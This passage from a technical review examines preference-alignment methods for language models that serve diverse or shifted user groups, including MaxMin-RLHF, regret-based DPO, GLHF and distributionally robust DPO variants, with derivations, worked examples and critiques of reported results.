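where $D$ limits the size of the features and $\epsilon$ measures how much group $u$'s preferences stand apart from the others'. With two groups and a single pair of responses, $\epsilon$ is the difference between the groups' preference probabilities. In the original two-group example, with its 80/20 split of comparisons, $\epsilon$ is 0.8. Multiplying by one minus the share gives 0.64 for group 2, exactly the distance between its 10% preference for A and the pooled 74%. For group 1 the product is only 0.16.

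The mismatch carries over to the policy. Chakraborty and colleagues define a group's alignment gap as the difference in its penalized reward between a policy tailored to the group and the one trained on the pooled reward. They prove a lower bound on this gap that rises as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive. (The bound as printed is proportional to $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$, but the proof sketch squares the reward mismatch, which suggests the square of that product.)

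They call this an impossibility result, and it does show that one pooled reward can't serve every group perfectly. It isn't by itself a reason to maximize the minimum, because separate rewards still have to be combined somehow, and no single policy can match every tailored policy when the groups conflict.

Their method has a clustering stage and a policy stage:

1. Start with several reward models, one for each presumed group.
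2. Assign each annotator to the reward model under which that annotator's recorded choices are most probable.
3. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons from its assigned annotators, and repeat the assignment until it settles.
4. Estimate every group's expected reward under the current policy and find the lowest.
5. Update the policy by reinforcement learning to raise that group's reward, minus the usual penalty for straying from the reference policy, then return to step 4.

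The objective of the policy stage is

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_u(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2, a small early language model, using film reviews. A simulated majority, which supplied 80% of the comparisons, preferred positive sentiment, and the minority preferred short responses. Training on a single reward produced positive but long responses, while MaxMin-RLHF produced responses that were both positive and short. The two preferences are compatible, so the experiment didn't require a choice between the groups.

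The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators. Each of three datasets contained two groups with different preferences. The clustering assigned every annotator to the correct group after four rounds. Single reward models did worse as the group sizes became less equal. On the first dataset, a model trained on equal numbers of annotators from each group predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the former group had ten times as many annotators, the figures were 71.6% and 42.0%.

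The next table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4 rated better than the original Tulu2-7B's when judging by each group's preferences. The second group is the minority in the 10:1 mix.

| Training | Dataset 1, first group | Dataset 1, second group | Dataset 2, first group | Dataset 2, second group | Dataset 3, first group | Dataset 3, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 mix | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
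| Single reward, 10:1 mix | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |

On all three datasets, training on a single reward at 10:1 left the minority worse off than before training. MaxMin-RLHF had the highest win rate for the second group each time, with little apparent harm to the first. But the paper describes clustering only on evenly mixed annotators, so the 10:1 row probably differs from MaxMin-RLHF in its data as well as its method. The 1:1 row is the fairer comparison, and there MaxMin-RLHF's advantage is 0.8 to 8 percentage points. The evaluation used 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, and the consistent direction of the differences is more persuasive than any one of them.

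### Where each group's zero lies

Finding the group with the lowest reward requires knowing how reward levels differ between groups, which preference comparisons don't show. The Bradley-Terry model uses only reward differences, so adding any constant to all of a group's rewards on a prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

In the 90/10 and 10/90 example, each group's reward is 2.2 higher for its preferred response than for the other. If the less preferred response has a reward of 0 and we ignore the penalty for leaving the reference policy, a policy that answers A with probability $q$ gives group 1 an expected reward of $2.2q$ and group 2 an expected reward of $2.2(1-q)$. The lower of the two is highest at $q = 50\%$. Adding 1 to both of group 2's rewards raises the best $q$ to 73%. Adding 2.2 raises it to 100%, so group 2 never receives its preferred response. The same annotator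 choices are consistent with all three solutions.

The algorithm in Chakraborty and colleagues' paper compares learned rewards without normalizing them. The group it treats as worst off could therefore depend on arbitrary offsets from reward model training. These offsets don't enter the calculation of the reported win rates, but they might have affected the policy being evaluated.

To combine several rewards, Xiong and Singh (2025) normalize them in *Projection Optimization* by requiring every reward to have the same average under a chosen base policy. One constant per group is enough, because offsets on individual prompts contribute the same total to every policy's expected reward. If developers use the reference policy as the base, a group's reward measures how much the group has gained since preference training began.

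That choice treats the reference policy as fair. If the reference policy already answers A ten times as often as B, any move towards B would help group 2 but put group 1 below zero. The max-min solution therefore leaves the policy unchanged, as with GR-DPO's zero margin.

Rewards are also hard to compare across groups because the Bradley-Terry model sets their scale by assuming that all annotators choose with the same consistency. If one group clicks carelessly, its choices are more random, so its fitted reward gaps shrink and its members appear to care less than they do.

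### The shortfall from a group's own best

Regret avoids the problem of levels because it is a difference between two rewards for the same group. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, define the regret of group $k$ as

$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k^*}[r_k] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k]$$

where $\pi_k^*$ is the best policy for that group alone. Any constant added to $r_k$ appears in both terms and cancels. The identity behind DPO then removes the reward model altogether, since a group's reward equals $\beta \log(\pi_k^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt:

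$$R_k(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k^*}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_k^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_k^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]$$

Their first algorithm, EM-DPO, learns one policy per presumed group of annotators without using group labels. It alternates between two steps. The first computes the probability that each annotator belongs to each group, using the current policies, the annotator's choices and the groups' estimated shares. The second retrains every policy with DPO, weighting each annotator's comparisons by those probabilities. An annotator who is 70% likely to belong to one group and 30% likely to belong to another counts towards both policies in those proportions, whereas MaxMin-RLHF assigns each annotator to exactly one group. Neither procedure can recover the groups reliably if each annotator supplies only one choice between two responses.

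The second algorithm combines the policies into one by minimizing the largest regret. It counts negative regrets as zero and penalizes moving away from the reference policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls this step MinMax-DPO. Solving the problem directly requires generating responses throughout training and scoring them under every group's policy, so Chidambaram and colleagues use a version that needs less computation. It gives each group a weight, trains briefly with DPO on annotators weighted by their likely groups, measures the regrets, and raises the weights of the groups with more regret. Another variant needs even less computation because it trains no new policy and only chooses how often to draw from each group's policy.

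They tested the weighted version on Mistral 7B, an open model, with simulated survey respondents from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each country's simulated answers followed its real distribution of opinion, so the data included disagreement within countries. A second dataset used three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites.

| Method | Largest regret, survey answers | Largest regret, personalities |
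|---|---|---|
| Min-max regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Ordinary DPO | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Equal mixture of the groups' policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |

The largest regret was 46% lower than with ordinary DPO on the survey data and 17% lower on the personalities. With equal group weights, every annotator counts the same and the method is ordinary DPO. The reweighting here was mild. At the reported step size of 0.01, a group whose regret stayed at 3.5 for all 20 rounds would finish with about twice the weight of a group with no regret. Those rounds also used about 160,000 training examples, more than three passes through the 48,000 survey comparisons, so longer training could explain part of the gain if the DPO baseline had a single pass.

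The measurement also depends on the clustering. EM-DPO inferred four groups from the three personalities, and Chidambaram and colleagues computed regret for those inferred groups. If the clustering merges a minority into a larger group, that minority's regret doesn't appear in the results.

Regret gives more weight to groups with strong preferences, which reverses the bias that a loss floor creates. If a group splits 55/45 between two responses, their rewards differ by only 0.2, so the group's regret on that comparison can't exceed 0.2. For a 90/10 split the limit is 2.2. Giving the undecided group little weight is reasonable if its members don't care which response they get, but wrong if the group consists of two opposed camps. Regret also leaves out problems that a policy trained for one group alone couldn't fix. A group whose language the model handles badly may therefore have almost no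 regret, even though it gets poor answers.

### The case for the worst off

A developer who minimizes an average has also decided how to weigh people against one another. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe loss functions generally as implicit rules for aggregating preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues justify their rule by an egalitarian principle they take from the economist Amartya Sen, that society should maximize the lowest utility of any individual. Applied to groups of annotators, the argument needs four premises:

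1. Everyone receives the same policy, so an improvement for one group can harm another.
2. It is possible to compare how well off different groups are.
3. A group's claim is no weaker because the group is small or supplied few labels.
4. A gain for the worst-off group outweighs any loss to the others, provided they don't become worse off than it.

Premise 1 fails if the model can tell who is asking and respond accordingly. Premise 2 requires choosing a zero point if the measure is reward, and a common unit if it is regret. Premise 3 is plausible because the number of labels often reflects whom a company happened to recruit, but it supports only equal weights for groups, so a developer could accept it and still maximize the average across groups.

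Premise 4 takes the argument from equal weights to the minimum. It is usually justified on the grounds that an average lets many small benefits outweigh a serious failure towards a few people. Chidambaram and colleagues give a similar reason for min-max regret, which they describe as a way to ensure that no group is severely underserved. But this reason is strongest when the worst-off group is doing badly in absolute terms. It doesn't obviously justify taking a large benefit from one group to give a slightly smaller group a trivial one when both are already well served.

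Suppose one policy gives 99% of people a reward of 10 and the remaining 1% a reward of 1, while another gives them 1.2 and 1.1. Maximizing the minimum selects the second policy, which raises the reward of the 1% by 0.1 and lowers everyone else's by 8.8. It would select the same policy if the smaller group were one person in a million. Shirali and colleagues disagree with MaxMin-RLHF and argue that a single policy should maximize the average reward across types of user, which would select the first policy here by 9.91 to 1.20. Averaging still requires the groups' rewards to be in comparable units, but not at comparable levels, because adding a constant to one group's rewards raises the average equally under every policy.

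A defender of the minimum can reply that such extreme trade-offs are unlikely when a penalty keeps the policy near its reference, and that developers can refuse to treat very small sets of people as groups. The first reply is an empirical guess. The second requires giving up part of premise 3 and leaves people outside the recognized groups without protection. Moving from individuals to groups already weakens the egalitarian case in this way, because a group's average can be high while some of its members are worse off than anyone in the group that receives the extra weight.

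### Rules between the mean and the minimum

Developers don't have to choose between these extremes. Xiong and Singh use a family of power means, in which $\alpha_i$ is the weight of reward $r_i$ and the weights sum to one:

$$\left(\sum_i \alpha_i\, r_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1$$

Setting $p$ to 1 gives the average. Lower values put more emphasis on low rewards, and the limit as $p$ goes to minus infinity is the minimum. In the 99% and 1% example, with weights equal to population shares, the first policy remains better until $p$ falls to about −26. If the badly served group is 20% of the population instead, the second policy becomes better at about −10. The intermediate rules therefore depend on both a group's size and how badly off it is, whereas the minimum does not depend on size.

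The other power means are more sensitive than max-min to where zero is set. Adding 100 to every reward would leave the max-min choice unchanged, but it would make the other power means behave almost like the average, because rewards of 1 and 10 would become 101 and 110, which are nearly equal in proportion. A developer who picks $p$ without a principled reason for where zero sits has not really decided how much priority the worst off should have.

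Xiong and Singh's main contribution is a way to optimize such rules with less computation. For a weighted average of rewards, the best policy is proportional to the product of the policies for the separate rewards, each raised to the power of its weight, so developers can combine existing policies without retraining. The other power means have no such formula. For these, Xiong and Singh define a target set of acceptable reward combinations and repeatedly move towards it, which turns each step into a weighted-average problem. When there are several groups, they assume that all groups share the same underlying rewards, such as helpfulness and safety, but weigh them differently. The algorithm can then search for a policy that meets every group's target or one that minimizes a combined measure of how far each group falls short.

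Another compromise sets a minimum level of welfare for each protected group and maximizes average welfare subject to those minimums. Brodkey and colleagues attribute a version of this approach to Latham and Moharrami. This approach fits the concern about severe neglect better than absolute priority does, because a group gets no special priority once it has reached its minimum. Setting the minimum still requires a welfare scale, which preference comparisons alone don't provide.

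### Guarantees for every group at once

Brodkey and colleagues aim for a separate guarantee to each group instead of minimizing the worst outcome. They compare the average utility a group gets from a policy with what it would get from its own best fixed lottery, a single probability distribution over responses for all its members. The group's distortion is the best lottery's average utility divided by the policy's. A distortion of 1 means no shortfall, and 2 means the group gets half the utility its best lottery would give.

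Their algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), learns from one comparison per user and allows overlapping groups. It keeps a lottery and a weight for each group and serves each user a weighted mixture of their groups' lotteries. The user's comparison then updates all of those groups. GLHF needs each user's group memberships at deployment, so it relaxes the first premise of the egalitarian argument instead of choosing among people who must share a policy.

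The guarantee assumes that all utilities lie on a common scale from 0 to 1 and that a user prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(\kappa\,(u_A - u_B))$. (The paper writes $\beta$ for $\kappa$, which is unrelated to the beta in DPO.) As the number of comparisons grows, every group's distortion is at most

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\kappa}+1}{e^{\kappa}-1}$$

This is 1.08 when $\kappa$ is 1, 2.07 when it is 4, and 5.0 when it is 10. The guarantee weakens as choices become more consistent because perfectly consistent choices show which response a person prefers but not by how much.

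When group membership carries no information about preferences, no algorithm can guarantee a better factor. Suppose $\kappa$ is 4 and 17% of users value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 83% value the special response at 0 and the others at 0.1. All comparisons split 50/50. The special response has an average utility of 0.17, about twice that of any other, but no number of comparisons can identify it. The result can be much better when groups are informative. If almost everyone in a group shares a favourite that the policy is free to choose, the group's distortion approaches 1.

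The experiments involved choosing from short lists of options and did not train a language model. In the first, 3,369 people had rated four coffees, and the learners received one simulated comparison per person. The second used ratings that Claude Haiku 4.5 generated under 16 personas for six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Nash learning from human feedback, the main baseline, looks for one lottery over the options that no other lottery beats in the population's pairwise comparisons.

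| Policy | Worst-group distortion, coffees | Worst-group distortion, answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF, whole population as one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of every option, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, both methods that learned a single lottery raised average welfare but left the worst-off group further behind than no training did. Most of GLHF's advantage came from serving groups differently, since the same algorithm did little better than Nash learning when it treated everyone as one group. Brodkey and colleagues used a reserved sample of ratings to select groups, partly for their unusual preferences, so the gain could be smaller for an arbitrary set of groups.

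### Equal training and wider gaps

Giving each group its own model removes the competition between groups, but the groups may still benefit unequally. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on the answers of 13 US demographic groups, defined by politics, gender, education, income and marital status. They used DPO to train a separate adapter, a small set of added parameters, for each group on each model. Groups within the same category, such as Democrats and Republicans, had the same questions and number of comparisons. The score was the share of held-out questions on which the model favoured the group's most common answer.

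Every group's score improved, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened in all five categories. The widening was statistically clear for politics, gender and marital status, but not for education or income. Democrats started ahead of Republicans and gained more, which roughly doubled the gap. Women started behind men, gained about three times as much, and overtook them. The political and gender orderings were the same in all four models. Zhao and colleagues trained each adapter only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

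Neither outvoting nor unequal amounts of data can explain these gaps. Whether they count as a failure depends on the measure. The lowest score rose in every category, so a max-min rule applied to scores would count the training as an improvement. Regret against the best policy available under the same budget would be close to zero for every group, because each already had its own adapter. Only a measure of inequality between groups got worse. Zhao and colleagues caution that unequal gains aren't in themselves unfair, since groups differ in how far their answers are from the original model's and how much their members agree.

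## Adversarial reweighting without group labels

GR-DPO needs group labels, and MaxMin-RLHF and EM-DPO need several choices from each annotator to infer the groups. Some datasets have neither, and the people who use a model may not resemble any group of annotators. Xu and colleagues therefore drop the groups and let the adversary change the distribution of the whole dataset within a set distance of the observed data, so the effect of their objective depends on how the developer measures that distance.

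### What the adversary may change

Suppose the dataset has $n$ comparisons. The observed distribution $\hat P$ gives each one a probability of $1/n$, and the adversary replaces it with a distribution $Q$ that gives comparison $i$ a probability of $q_i$. The KL divergence between the two is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P) = \sum_i q_i \log(n q_i)$$

The KL divergence of the adversary's weights from uniform weights over the $n$ comparisons is zero when all the weights are equal and $\log n$ when one comparison has all the weight. Putting any probability on a comparison outside the dataset makes the divergence infinite, so a KL ambiguity set lets the adversary reweight the observed comparisons but not add others.

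Total variation is the share of probability that $Q$ places differently from $\hat P$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(Q, \hat P) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|q_i - \tfrac{1}{n}\right|$$

Total variation measures how much probability moves but not how far, so in its general form it would let the adversary move all the probability it is allowed to move onto the worst possible comparison, even if no annotator ever saw it. When the algorithm considers only observed comparisons, as in the formula above, the adversary can again only reweight them.

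The Wasserstein distance does depend on how far probability moves. It starts from a distance $d(z, z')$ between any two comparisons and finds the cheapest plan $\gamma$ for turning one distribution into the other:

$$W_p(Q, \hat P) = \Big(\min_\gamma \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}\,[d(z,z')^p]\Big)^{1/p}$$

Here the adversary can move a comparison to a nearby one that isn't in the data, such as a rewording of the same question. It can also reverse a label if the distance allows it. With $p = 1$ and a distance of 1 per reversal, a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary reverse up to 10% of the labels. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the shifts protected against depend on the choice of set as well as its radius, and that the distance may not reflect what people consider similar. For example, inserting "not" into a response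 barely changes its text but may reverse its meaning.

The radius has to be large enough to include any population the developer wants to protect. In the two-group example, raising group 2's share from 20% to 50% requires a radius of 0.3 in total variation or 0.22 in KL divergence. Including a dataset made up only of group 2 requires 0.8 or 1.61. But at that radius, the adversary could instead put all its weight on the labels for B, including those from group 1. This gives a loss of 1.347 under the DPO policy, compared with 1.242 for group 2. The worst-case loss is then an upper bound on group 2's loss, but training optimizes for a distribution that matches neither group.

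A single radius also covers every kind of change. *TPO* (2026) objects that the sets Xu and colleagues use do not distinguish between changes in which groups appear, in their prompts, and in what they prefer on a given prompt. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) restricts the adversary more by putting a separate set around the probability of each label.

### KLDPO and its exponential weights

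Xu and colleagues call the version with a KL set Kullback-Leibler DPO (KLDPO). For a fixed model, the adversary's problem is to maximize the weighted loss $\sum_i q_i \ell_i$ while keeping the KL divergence within the radius $\rho$ and the weights summing to one. Attaching a multiplier $\tau$ to the radius and $\mu$ to the sum gives

$$\sum_i q_i \ell_i - \tau\Big(\sum_i q_i \log(n q_i) - \rho\Big) - \mu\Big(\sum_i q_i - 1\Big)$$

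Setting the derivative with respect to $q_i$ to zero gives $\ell_i - \tau\,(\log(n q_i) + 1) - \mu = 0$. Solving for $q_i$ and rescaling, we get

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/\tau)}$$

The published formula also subtracts the mean loss inside the exponential, which cancels when the weights are rescaled. GR-DPO's weights have the same exponential form, but they apply to groups and accumulate over training, whereas KLDPO's depend only on each comparison's current loss.

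The multiplier $\tau$ acts as a temperature. Take three comparisons with losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0.

| Temperature | Weight, loss 0.1 | Weight, loss 0.5 | Weight, loss 2.0 | Weighted loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (plain average) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 1.55 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 1.89 | 0.81 |

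The effect on training is stronger than one would expect from the weights alone, because DPO's gradient is already larger for comparisons that the model fits badly. The comparison with a loss of 2.0 supplies 64% of the total gradient with respect to the margins under plain DPO, and 89% under KLDPO with a temperature of 1.

In the exact problem, the radius determines the temperature. The practical algorithm fixes the temperature instead, so the radius varies during training. At the start, every comparison has a loss of 0.693, so all the weights are equal and the radius is effectively zero. The radius grows as the losses spread out.

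A loss of 2.0 means the model gives the labelled preference a probability of 13.5%. The annotator may belong to a minority or may have clicked the wrong button, and KLDPO gives the comparison the same weight in either case. Dr. DPO gives such comparisons less weight, on the assumption that a mistake is more likely.

### How KLDPO treats an outvoted group

In the two-group example, the model applies one margin to a prompt on which a share $p$ of the labels favours A. The two sides pull equally hard when

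$$p\,\sigma(m)^{-1/\tau}\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big) = (1-p)\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)^{-1/\tau}\,\sigma(m)$$

which simplifies to

$$m = \frac{\tau}{1+\tau}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

KLDPO therefore shrinks DPO's margin by a fixed factor and never reverses it.

| Objective | Margin | Implied preference for A | Group 1 loss | Group 2 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.05 | 74% | 0.406 | 1.242 |
| KLDPO, temperature 1 | 0.52 | 63% | 0.518 | 0.936 |
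| KLDPO, temperature 0.1 | 0.10 | 52% | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| GR-DPO | 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |

On this prompt KLDPO falls between DPO and GR-DPO without using group labels. But KLDPO applies the same shrinkage to prompts on which nobody disagrees. With a fixed temperature, it minimizes a sum of terms $\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$, so a model that can set each prompt's margin independently will shrink every margin by the same factor. Given enough data, such a model reaches exactly the same solution as plain DPO with beta multiplied by $1 + 1/\tau$. A temperature of 1 is equivalent to doubling beta, and 0.1 to multiplying it by 11.

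In a real model, which shares parameters across prompts, the reweighting can do more than a larger beta because it determines which errors the model corrects at the expense of others. Still, the calculation suggests using DPO with a larger beta as a control in experiments. If KLDPO does better than DPO on shifted preferences, it may only be because the policy has stayed closer to the reference policy.

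### WDPO and the gradient penalty

Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) is harder to compute, since the adversary can move comparisons to places where there are no data. Xu and colleagues approximate it by adding a penalty to the DPO loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(z_i;\theta) + \rho_0 \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left\|\nabla_z\, \ell(z_i;\theta)\right\|^2}$$

The gradient in the penalty is with respect to the comparison $z$, not the model's parameters, so it measures how steeply the loss rises when the data change slightly. Suppose the adversary moves comparison $i$ a small distance $\delta_i$ in the worst direction. If $g_i$ is the size of the gradient at comparison $i$, the loss on it rises by about $\delta_i g_i$. With $p = 2$, the root mean square of the distances can't exceed the radius. The adversary raises the average loss most by making each $\delta_i$ proportional to $g_i$, and the increase is then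 the radius times the root mean square of the $g_i$, which is the penalty.

By the chain rule, $g_i$ is the sensitivity of the margin to changes in the text, multiplied by one minus the implied preference probability. WDPO therefore also gives more weight to comparisons that the model fits badly, but mainly where a small change in wording would alter the margin. If the sensitivity were 1 for all three comparisons in the earlier example, the root mean square of the $g_i$ would be 0.55. With $\rho_0$ at 0.01, the penalty would add about 0.006 to an average loss of 0.87, although sensitivities in a real model could be much larger.

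The approximation loses several things:

- It is accurate only for small moves. The result behind it assumes a radius that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the dataset grows, so it doesn't justify using the penalty for a large fixed shift.
- Text and labels are discrete. A gradient needs a continuous representation, such as the vectors that a language model uses for words, and most small moves in that space lead to points that correspond to no text.
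- A label reversal is a jump, not a small move, so the penalty leaves it out, even though the original Wasserstein set may permit it.

Training on the penalty also requires differentiating a gradient, which takes a lot of compute. Xu and colleagues ran only KLDPO on their largest model because they had limited computing resources.

The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares WDPO to robust control, where a controller is designed to work despite errors in its model of how the world responds to its actions. In WDPO the uncertainty is about the preference data, and the Wasserstein distance determines which alternative data distributions count as close to the observed one.

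### Total variation and shifts in prompts

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, address another problem, in which users ask different kinds of questions from those in the training data. They build robust versions of DPO and of the two-step method that trains a reward model and then a policy. In the two-step version, the reward model minimizes its worst-case loss over a total variation set, and the policy then maximizes its worst-case penalized reward over a similar set. The DPO version minimizes the worst-case loss instead of the average loss.

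All three algorithms draw a small batch, solve for the worst-case weights within the radius, and take a gradient step with them. The solution moves probability from the comparisons with the lowest losses to the one with the highest. For losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0, a radius of 0.2 gives weights of 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, and a radius of 0.4 gives 0, 0.27 and 0.73. KLDPO at a temperature of 1 also gives the highest-loss comparison a weight of about 0.73, but it doesn't reduce the lowest-loss comparison's weight to zero. At a radius of 1, only the comparison with the highest loss gets any weight.

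In the two-step route, the policy step reweights only prompts, because the policy generates its own responses. Reward modelling and DPO instead train on labelled comparisons. If a prompt appears only once, upweighting it also upweights its label, so the adversary upweights examples with confusing labels as readily as those with unfamiliar prompts.

Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B models on 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection. The next table gives percentage accuracies. RewardBench tests whether a model ranks the better of two responses higher, and HHH Alignment and MT-Bench are preference datasets outside the training collection.

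| Radius | Reward model, RewardBench | DPO, Unified-Feedback | DPO, HHH Alignment | DPO, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.3 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

For reward models, small radii made little difference on average. The best gain was 0.6 points, with standard errors of 0.4 and 0.5. In that case, the reasoning score rose from 66.8 to 71.4, while the score on difficult chat examples fell from 45.0 to 42.5. Larger radii hurt performance badly. A radius of 0.8, the size needed to cover a group with 20% of the data, lowered performance by 18 points, and at 1.0 the model did no better than guessing.

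The paper highlights a gain of 23.4 points on one subset of the reasoning tasks. That figure comes from a single run at a radius of 0.4. At that radius, the mean reasoning score over five runs was 14.7 points lower than with standard training.

DPO tolerated large radii much better, and its accuracy on data from the training collection rose steadily with the radius. This is odd because a worst-case objective should normally give up some average performance. Perhaps standard DPO had not trained for long enough. Moving weight to badly fitted comparisons makes the gradient larger, so robust DPO may have gained partly by learning faster.

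In the two-step route, Mandal and colleagues replaced the policy algorithm they had analysed with a modified proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning method for this purpose. With a radius of 0.1 for both steps, accuracy rose from 66.9 to 68.1 on HHH Alignment and from 59.9 to 61.6 on MT-Bench. With a radius of 0.2, accuracy was slightly lower than with standard training on both benchmarks.

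### How much data the guarantees require

Xu and colleagues show that the error in plain DPO's learned parameters shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$ for $n$ comparisons, while their bound for WDPO and KLDPO shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$.

The results assume a log-linear policy with bounded features and parameters. They also assume that the comparisons cover every direction in feature space under every distribution in the ambiguity set. The coverage assumption may fail if the adversary can concentrate its weight on a few comparisons. For KLDPO, the constant in the bound grows exponentially as the lowest permitted temperature falls.

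The slower rate comes from the method of proof. Plain DPO's gradient is an average of independent terms with a known formula, so its error is easy to bound. In the robust case, the worst distribution changes with the parameters, so the same calculation fails. Xu and colleagues instead bound the error in the worst-case loss, which is of order $n^{-1/2}$. The loss curves upwards from its minimum at least as fast as a parabola, so the squared parameter error is at most of that order, and the parameter error is at most of order $n^{-1/4}$.

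A weak upper bound doesn't prove that learning is slow. The two rates also describe convergence to different targets. Plain DPO converges to the best parameters for the observed distribution, while the robust methods converge to the best parameters for the worst case, so more data would not bring plain DPO closer to the robust solution.

In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2025) found a gap in the proof. It uses an inequality that holds for parameters fixed in advance, but applies it to parameters selected by training on the same data. A valid proof needs a bound that holds for all parameters at once. Sahu and Wells give such a bound for their own method, and it depends explicitly on the number of features. A similar repair may well work for WDPO and KLDPO.

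Their method, DRO-REBEL, builds on an algorithm called REBEL (regression to relative reward). At each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ generates two responses to a prompt, $y$ and $y'$, and a reward model scores them. Training then fits the change in the policy's log-probabilities to the difference in reward:

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]\right)^2$$

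where $\eta$ controls the size of the update. DRO-REBEL minimizes the worst-case expectation of this squared loss over a KL, Wasserstein or chi-squared set. (The chi-squared version gives weight only to losses above a threshold, in proportion to the excess.) For log-linear policies, the curvature of the squared loss doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, which makes the analysis easier than for DPO's logistic loss.

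Sahu and Wells prove that the parameter error of DRO-REBEL shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, for KL and Wasserstein sets, which matches the rate for training without robustness. The proof assumes linear rewards, log-linear policies and good coverage at every round, along with further technical conditions. In the introduction, they say that the same argument gives this faster rate for WDPO and KLDPO, which are robust forms of DPO. In the conclusion, they only conjecture it, subject to conditions on the DPO loss that still need checking.

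Mandal and colleagues bound the worst-case loss instead of the parameter error. For log-linear policies, their robust DPO comes within $\epsilon$ of the lowest worst-case loss after about $1/\epsilon^2$ steps, each using a batch of about $1/\epsilon^2$ comparisons. The batches must be large because the worst weights within a small batch are a biased estimate of the worst weights over the whole dataset.

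As with GR-DPO, none of these guarantees covers a full language model. Those for WDPO and KLDPO apply to the exact worst-case objectives, not to the versions that use a gradient penalty or a fixed temperature.

### Tests on emotions and reward objectives

Xu and colleagues first tested their methods on GPT-2. They trained a classifier to score text for five emotions and combined two of the scores, anger and fear, into a reward, using a weighted average in one version and a weighted geometric mean in the other. Training labels came from a mixture with 10% weight on anger and 90% on fear. For evaluation, they varied the weight on anger from 0 to 100%.

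DPO performed best near the training mixture and got worse as the weight moved towards anger. Xu and colleagues report that WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable across the range. Sahu and Wells repeated the experiment, described the improvement over DPO as modest, and found larger gains for their own methods, especially the chi-squared one.

The labels in this experiment were very noisy. The emotion scores lie between 0 and 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model the label favours the higher-reward response with at most 73% probability. An adversary that upweights high-loss examples will therefore often upweight random labels instead of preferences for anger. Shrinking the margins would also make a policy less sensitive to the choice of emotion. Neither paper's main results include DPO with a larger beta, which would show how much of the stability comes from smaller margins.

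The second experiment used ArmoRM, an open reward model that scores responses on 19 objectives. Xu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on three pairs of objectives in turn: truthfulness and complexity, helpfulness and coherence, and correctness and helpfulness. They then scored its responses on five objectives. Depending on the pair, three to five of these had not been used in training.

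KLDPO and WDPO beat DPO on all five objectives for every training pair, including the objectives used in training, where there was no shift to protect against. So the robust methods may have reduced overfitting in general. Training lasted four epochs (passes through the data). In a separate experiment with the same base model, DPO's benchmark scores were slightly better after two epochs than after four.

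### Leaderboard results

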